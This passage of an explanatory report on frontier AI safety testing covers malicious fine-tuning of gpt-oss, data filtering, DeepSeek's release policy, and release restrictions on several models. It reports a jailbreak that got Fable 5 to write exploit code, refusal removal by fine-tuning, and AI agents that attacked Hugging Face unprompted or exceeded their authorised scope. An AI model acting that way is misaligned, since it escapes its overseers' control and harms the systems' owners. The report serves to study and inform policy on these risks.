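| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that call for practical know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in protocols that experts had used but not put online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

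The third test shows why testing only the released version isn't enough. That version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for an expert. But it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even with training aimed at that task.

SecureBio gave the models four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

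The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Neither model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the improvement in biology, but gpt-oss had not refused any of the cybersecurity tasks to begin with, and browsing rarely helped with them. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early.

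Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker may be able to make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when attacking a live system.

### What could the comparison settle?

OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss its researchers could make with o3 and with existing open-weight models. If it was weaker than o3, it was presumably below the High threshold too. If existing open-weight models were nearly as capable, publishing another would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of models people could already download, but would not substantially advance it. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, as did other considerations such as threat models and available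 safeguards.

Outside reviewers commented on the method, but OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the training. SecureBio, also an outside group, tested the dangerous version, but OpenAI's own staff had made that version, and nobody independent had tried to make a more dangerous one.

The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models, which might have scored higher if they had, so the comparison may overstate gpt-oss's marginal risk. But the study may underestimate the worst case, which it was meant to estimate, because a determined adversary might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try adding back the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. An adversary can also wait for better methods of fine-tuning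 and scaffolding, and once the weights are published, OpenAI can't respond by tightening a filter.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that test scores leave out things that could matter to an abuser, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. They also warn that if developers compare each release only with earlier ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, open-weight models could reach a High or Critical level through a series of small steps, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. They think even small open-weight models might reach the High level if AI keeps improving at a similar pace.

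Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing baseline, under its own framework and without external oversight. The objection is fair, though OpenAI at least published its method and results for others to criticise. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Whose worst case?

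The worst case depends on who the adversary is. James Zhang's taxonomy describes threat actors by six attributes, including technical skill and available time. He sorts each attribute into tiers, drawing on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity where it exists. The taxonomy applies to any frontier model, but he considers it particularly urgent for open-weight developers because they can't correct a wrong assumption after release.

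In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues specified their adversary's skill, infrastructure and money, but said much less about organisation and time. Their description also fits the person who modifies the model better than the person who uses it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about help given to novices, and a novice could not have assembled some of the training data. But a skilled group could do the fine-tuning once and share the result, as people have done with thousands of models whose refusals they removed. A profile of a single attacker can miss this division of labour, so a developer may need one profile for the person who modifies the model and another for the person who uses it.

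Describing the adversary more precisely makes a test easier to interpret, but the test still can't prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic can still restrict it after release. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model has to resolve it before release or accept the risk.

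### Can developers make the weights themselves safer?

Some researchers try to make models resist malicious fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, the developer adjusts a finished model so that it is harder to bring out dangerous behaviour with further training. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people can defeat current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

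A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, 8–9% of the total. A milder version had a small language model review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The review used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

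The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Attackers had usually defeated earlier protections within a few hundred steps. But the original training used far more text, 550 billion tokens, so someone with much more text and computing power than the researchers used might still be able to restore the knowledge.

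The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness, since web browsing was one of the main reasons the fine-tuned gpt-oss got better at biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well alongside circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. But every defence they tested, alone or combined, failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with the information.

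We also don't know how well filtering works on frontier models. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored about 50% on a four-option biology test, where guessing would score 25%. Results from OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

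One possible explanation is that OpenAI left too much biology in the training data. A model trained on half the biology texts may still learn most of the biology. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove the dangerous topics entirely. Casper and colleagues, reviewing the research in March 2026, suspect that results depend on such details, but they say developers often don't report how much data they filtered. They also consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

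The reviewed studies suggest that protection lasts longer when developers remove knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering. Removal works less well for a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as producing abusive language. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A developer might be able to publish a useful model with little knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a model with no knowledge of software flaws would be bad at programming.

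### Other precautions before and after publication

The UK AI Security Institute rates training-data filtering and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. In a full-access audit, testers can fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings. Filtering reduces the risk, and an audit measures how much risk remains and whether the filtering worked. The institute describes these ratings as its technical staff's best guesses.

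Its other suggestions give less protection. Developers can release filters and monitoring software with the weights. Users can easily disable these tools, but they help honest businesses build safer products and may stop unsophisticated abusers. Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators trace a modified model, but people can get around them with some effort.

Developers can also release a model in stages or check who is using it, which gives them evidence from real users while they can still change their plans. If a serious flaw appears after publication, they can stop offering the download and try to move people to a safer replacement. Stopping the download slows the model's spread but leaves existing copies in use. For a high-risk model, the institute's list also includes not publishing the weights.

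### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek built its reputation on models that anyone could download. On 3 December 2026, it published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable ones. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese technology site's summary of the policy, describes three levels:

| Level | The model's capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
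|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model online and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis against the company's "red lines", strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | The red-line analysis must show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek must document internally |

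The red lines mark the risks DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between those limits and the risk that remains after precautions. The company assesses four areas separately: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. A model that is weaker than its rivals overall can therefore reach L3 if it is unusually good at hacking. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API doesn't automatically allow the company to publish the weights.

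If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin for an L3 model, it can delay publication, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The company's ethics committee must approve L2 releases. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report, says that the committee will have at least seven members, who may include outside experts, and that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year.

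Online filters aren't included when a model's weights are published, and DeepSeek's policy addresses this by planning to test candidates for download with those filters switched off. This may be a weaker test than OpenAI's. Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and a model that refuses can look harmless, as gpt-oss did when it scored zero. A test "without guardrails" could mean removing the refusals as well, but neither IT之家 nor Exame describes any malicious fine-tuning to increase the model's abilities.

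Another weakness of the first two levels is that they depend on what other companies have published. If a competitor released a more capable open-weight model after little or no testing, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 and face fewer conditions, although it would be just as dangerous. This is the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Fixed red lines applied at every level could prevent it, but the analysis is compulsory only at L2 and L3. The Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that DeepSeek bases its limits on expert judgement and will revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop.

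DeepSeek says it remains committed to openness, and it has not announced that it will withhold any particular model. Still, the policy is a change from July 2026, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* in the Russian newspaper АиФ. It is not yet clear how strictly the company will apply the policy, and outsiders may have trouble checking because the company has to document the safety margin only internally.

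### What other open-weight developers do

Few developers have published anything like the gpt-oss study. Google, Meta and OpenAI have reported looking into filtering harmful material from their training data, but the UK AI Security Institute says the details of their current methods and how well they work are not public.

Chinese developers have usually published even less about their safety tests, though they may have run tests they didn't publish. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek tested its models internally for severe risks. It added that Chinese companies, unlike their American competitors, did not announce such results. A year later, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years and found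 published safety test results for only about 31 of them (3.6%), according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The count doesn't separate frontier models from small or specialised ones that may have needed little testing, so it probably overstates the gap for the most dangerous models.

The same report says Alibaba and Tencent recently released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. The protection this gives depends on how the companies did it. If they trained the models to refuse hacking requests, anyone who has the weights can probably reverse the change easily. If they removed the relevant material before training, restoring the abilities could take much more work, although the evidence for that comes from small models and biology. A tester could measure the protection by fine-tuning the models on hacking tasks and tracking how quickly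 the abilities return.

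## Has testing ever delayed or changed a release?

In 2026, test results or fears about a model's abilities led to restrictions on at least five frontier models. The developer's own safety policy clearly required the restrictions only for GPT-6 Astra. In the other cases, the developer went beyond its policy or the US government intervened.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise, which was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came to define those levels and the protections each one needed. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. GovAI, an AI governance institute, points out in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower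 any of the protections it already had.

Anthropic's reason was competition. It argues that if one company stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. The critics have a point, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. But Anthropic could reply that if it had kept the promise, the same dangerous models might have been built anyway, with one fewer careful developer in the field.

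Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

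These promises cover few models. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. A model could be very useful to a hacker or a bioterrorist long before that. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause for such a model. It does promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do.

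The policy also allows Anthropic to justify a release partly by its marginal risk when the danger from the whole industry is high. In that case, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and explain the benefits of going ahead. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

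OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release once a model reaches the Critical level. However, the April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

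It is hard to tell from such documents what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and it was unclear who had the final say. A policy that combined the best commitments already in use would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised considerably more by adopting each other's commitments. The study assessed only written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

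### Claude Mythos Preview: for selected defenders only

Anthropic saw signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before giving its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, it held a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The review concerned the model's own conduct, and the results were good enough for staff to start using the model.

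The danger of abuse led to a much larger restriction in April, when Anthropic gave a model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human guidance. This ability helps people repair software, but it would also help criminals break into it.

Outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested the model for cyber, chemical, biological and other risks. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it took their results into account, but it bases the decision to limit access on what the model could do in Anthropic's own tests. It also says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit access. The policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

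### Claude Fable 5: suspended three days after launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

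The US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the method was said to give Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. If so, anyone could have gained the hacking abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for its partners.

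Anthropic denied that the bypass added much to what an attacker could already do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight other models tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made its order public. Outsiders could therefore examine only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

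The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a serious flaw. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak may get some of these requests through without unlocking anything harmful, and Anthropic said the Amazon method was of this kind. It argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

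Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99% of attempts but also interrupted more harmless programming work. CAISI, the US testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong. That praise for the old safeguards makes the suspension harder to explain, unless the government had undisclosed concerns.

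On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases.

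Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score very low on the first. A shared scale could make it easier to decide which findings justify a suspension, but the companies drafting it would also be affected by its results.

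### GPT-5.6 Sol: a preview at the government's request

Before launching the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. The government asked for a limited release first. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It released them to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

OpenAI's own threshold did not require this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox in which Sol, the most capable of the three models in the series, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol never produced a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. OpenAI treated all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

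OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time on automated attacks that looked for universal jailbreaks, and it also hired outside experts. According to the security company Penligent, which cites the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked those specific methods, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

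The testers' findings led to repairs, but there is no sign that these findings, or any from the preview, determined the release date. OpenAI said it would use the two-week preview for more red-teaming and to see whether its filters interfered with legitimate work. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models before the public release.

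The government was harsher with Fable 5 than with Sol, although the safeguard results alone would have suggested the opposite. It took Fable 5 away from everyone even though testers had found no universal jailbreak for it, while the public got Sol after 13 days despite testers repeatedly finding universal jailbreaks. Differences between the models may justify some of this. Mythos 5 was probably better at hacking, so a failure of Fable 5's safeguards could have been more dangerous, and OpenAI had repaired Sol's known weaknesses before the public could exploit them.

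OpenAI accepted the limited start as a short-term step but objected to making it standard practice, because it kept the model from ordinary users and from many of the people who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. The request may not have been entirely optional, since according to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval.

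### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold that did slow development

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that its internal evaluations could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its testing and security and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter security rules. If it had waited for proof of those capabilities, it would have kept developing a possibly dangerous model under weaker protections.

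After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and announced this on 1 September. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the public version two days after the announcement but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse.

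The 27 days between the first warning and the release don't measure the delay, because OpenAI had not missed an announced release date. But OpenAI did change how it developed the model and which functions it offered, and it cited the threshold in its own framework as the reason. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a working gate, although OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the decisive tests and judged when it had done enough.

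Outside testers had much less influence on the date. OpenAI published Apollo Research's doubts about its own reassuring results and released the model.

### When the model itself is the problem

Some of the summer's delays had little to do with abuse. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned only a week later that its agents had attacked Hugging Face unprompted. The company then paused new model training for two weeks while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra.

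The two kinds of danger still overlapped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the attack and the early evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards during training. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts on its own. But the remedies differ. Refusals, account checks and limited access can keep a criminal from using the model, but they do little to stop it from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

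GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the second kind. OpenAI had planned a public release in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Limiting the model to trusted users would not have solved this, which may explain why OpenAI shelved the whole release, although it had held back only some functions of the previous model. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a test, but it is weak evidence about how developers respond to findings that a model could be abused.

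### Releases with hurried, late or missing reports

Companies have also released models with much less caution. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary that includes safety test results, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month.

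When a report came late, the first users and any outsiders who might have objected had to take the model's safety on trust, even if the company had run the tests. The explanation for GPT-4.1 also shows a weakness in voluntary reporting, since the developer decides which of its models count as frontier.

Even when reports appear on time, the testing may have been rushed. The UK AI Security Institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround", according to miclchen. Just over four months later, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which had not had enough time to make one. In both cases the launch date seems to have determined how much testing was possible, whereas a release gate would delay the launch until the testing was done.

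Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It caught them in time to take them into account, but it was not confident that it had found them all. A company with a shorter schedule might have launched before noticing any of them.

SemiAnalysis found that many Chinese developers have published no safety results for most of their models. Their releases are the hardest to assess because outsiders can't tell whether a test raised concerns that the company ignored.

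### Who made the difference?

| Model | Main concern | Who found it | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Abuse | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Access for selected defenders only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Abuse | Amazon's researchers, after release | US government | An 18-day suspension and a new filter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abuse | OpenAI, which showed the government what the model could do | US government, by request | A 13-day limited preview |
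| GPT-6 Astra | Mostly abuse | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI, under its own policy | Slower development and restricted cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's own conduct | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | Planned October release shelved |

The table doesn't include the commissioned outside testers. Their work mostly affected safeguards. The UK institute's jailbreaks led OpenAI to repair Sol, and such repairs may have prevented real attacks. No public evidence shows that an outside tester's report alone made a developer postpone one of these releases. Amazon's researchers came closest to causing a halt, but they needed a government to act on their report.

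Developers' staff see a model months earlier than outsiders do, when plans are easier to change, and they can speak directly to the people who set the release date. An outsider who receives a near-final version a week before launch can usually hope only for a quick fix. Outside tests may also have had unrecorded influence. For example, Anthropic says that external results contributed to its assessment of Mythos Preview, and a reassuring result can lead a company to relax a restriction it was considering.

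None of the five models in the table is known to have been cancelled because of the danger of abuse. The usual result was narrower access, sometimes for only a few weeks. This is an attractive compromise because developers can still earn money from the model and learn from its users. It was possible because all five models were closed. Earlier, in 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models for extra tests before releasing them.

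Companies also have reasons to publicise restrictions that make their products sound powerful, as critics suspected with GPT-2. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened with Mythos Preview, because the evidence for the danger came mainly from the company that limited access. But the known cases could also understate how often testing changes a release, because the public may never hear about a model that a developer quietly drops or delays after a bad result.

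## Should public release wait until flaws are corrected?

When testers find a flaw in a closed model, the developer can repair it before or after launch. Delaying the launch protects the public from the flaw, but it also keeps a useful model from people who would do no harm with it. This choice mainly applies to closed models, because a developer can't repair weights that people have already downloaded.

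### The argument for waiting

The argument for waiting has four premises: tests find serious flaws, developers can reduce those flaws, a release would expose people to them, and the harm that waiting prevents outweighs its disadvantages.

Test results support the first premise well, at least for safeguards, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. But how serious a jailbreak is depends on what the model can then help someone do, so the developer also needs to know the model's capabilities.

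The second premise is partly true. Anthropic and OpenAI blocked particular attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but new ones may still work. Such fixes usually make abuse slower and harder, but not impossible.

The third premise holds when a model offers abusers something new, because people can't abuse a model they can't reach. It is weaker when a rival already sells a model that helps them just as much. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, since both the harm and the downsides of delay are hard to measure.

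Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that does badly in independent tests, as it can with an aircraft. He had earlier supported only transparency rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a law written too soon might have missed them. He changed his mind in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to computer security.

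*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis, proposes a milder rule. Companies would voluntarily submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate" at which a regulator could also demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

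Others compare AI with medicines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, recalls that he asked the US Senate in 2023 for "preflight testing" modelled on the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's risks and benefits. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, made a similar proposal in October 2026. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) quotes him as saying that convincing the FDA a drug is safe takes about a billion dollars of work, and that AI should face at least that requirement. According to openparliament.ca, the physicist Max Tegmark argued more generally to Canadian legislators that if the law treated AI companies like other companies, they could not sell a product that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons.

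AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The result doesn't show how many of them would accept a delay to a product they wanted to use.

### How far do the comparisons with drugs and aircraft hold?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the comparison with drugs in detail. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The threat of refusal gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. Firms also want to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will judge their next product.

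These incentives would probably work for AI, where the same few companies release new models every few months. At present, though, evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that this reliance leads to short testing windows and limited access. A regulator with the power to refuse a release could require companies to give evaluators enough time and access.

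The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other respects. A drug stays the same molecule after approval. A model's abilities can change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Drug regulators also know a great deal about what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades and can count cases in a trial, whereas nobody has a reliable list of the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone their probabilities.

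Drug regulators can also see the trials, because hospitals, research funders and official registers keep records of them, but an AI developer may not document its internal tests at all. Thieves can steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused and does no harm.

Aircraft certification is a useful comparison because it deals with complicated machines that can kill many people at once. The comparison is limited because people who want to abuse a model search for its weak points, while bad weather is not aimed at an aircraft's. Model testers have no record of the worst jailbreak equivalent to the record of the worst storm, which engineers can use to test a wing.

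Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could close some of the gaps. *Certified Safe* (2024) also calls for serious consideration of an approval system, but recommends that governments lay the groundwork before applying it to frontier models.

Speed is another difference. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that this is too slow for medicines designed with AI. In Sky News Arabia's *FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the analyst Alan al-Qareh objects to Hinton's proposal because, he says, a model is out of date within six months, so years of testing would deliver only obsolete ones. This is a good argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but a much weaker one against Hassabis's proposal, which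 would take 30 days at most.

### When does a delay pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows what supporters and opponents of a delay would have to agree on. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *H* the harm if the developer releases it with that flaw, and *f* the share of the harm that a repair would remove. Let *C* be the cost of each month of delay and *d* the number of months. Waiting pays if

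*p* × *f* × *H* > *C* × *d*

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm, and a repair would remove half of it. The expected benefit of the repair is 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $0.5 billion. If each month of delay costs $0.2 billion, the developer can wait up to 2.5 months before the delay costs more than it saves. These numbers are invented, and changing any one of them changes the answer a great deal:

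| Change to the example | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months |
| Chance of a serious flaw is 1% instead of 10% | About a week |
| Repair removes 10% of the harm instead of 50% | Two weeks |
| Harm is $100 billion instead of $10 billion | 25 months |
| Delay costs $1 billion a month instead of $0.2 billion | Two weeks |

A developer can use the rule to judge whether a delay is worthwhile as a whole, but also needs to know when to stop. In the example, the expected harm before any repair is $1 billion and each month of waiting costs $0.2 billion, so each month has to remove at least another 20% of the original harm. If the first month's work removes 40% and the second month's removes 10%, the two months together pass the test, since they avert $0.5 billion of harm and cost $0.4 billion. But the developer should still release after the first month, because the second averts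 only $0.1 billion.

Nobody can estimate most of these inputs well. If "flaw" means a universal jailbreak, *p* is close to 1, and the uncertainty is about whether anyone would use it to cause serious harm. Testers can measure how well a repair blocks the attack they know about, but not how much of the total harm it prevents (*f*), because attackers may find another way in. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 stopped the known attack more than 99% of the time, but *f* may be far lower.

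*H* is the hardest to estimate. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the AI industry's recent safety lapses caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. We therefore have almost no data for calculating an average, and a single rare disaster could account for most of it. *H* should also exclude harm that abusers could cause with existing models.

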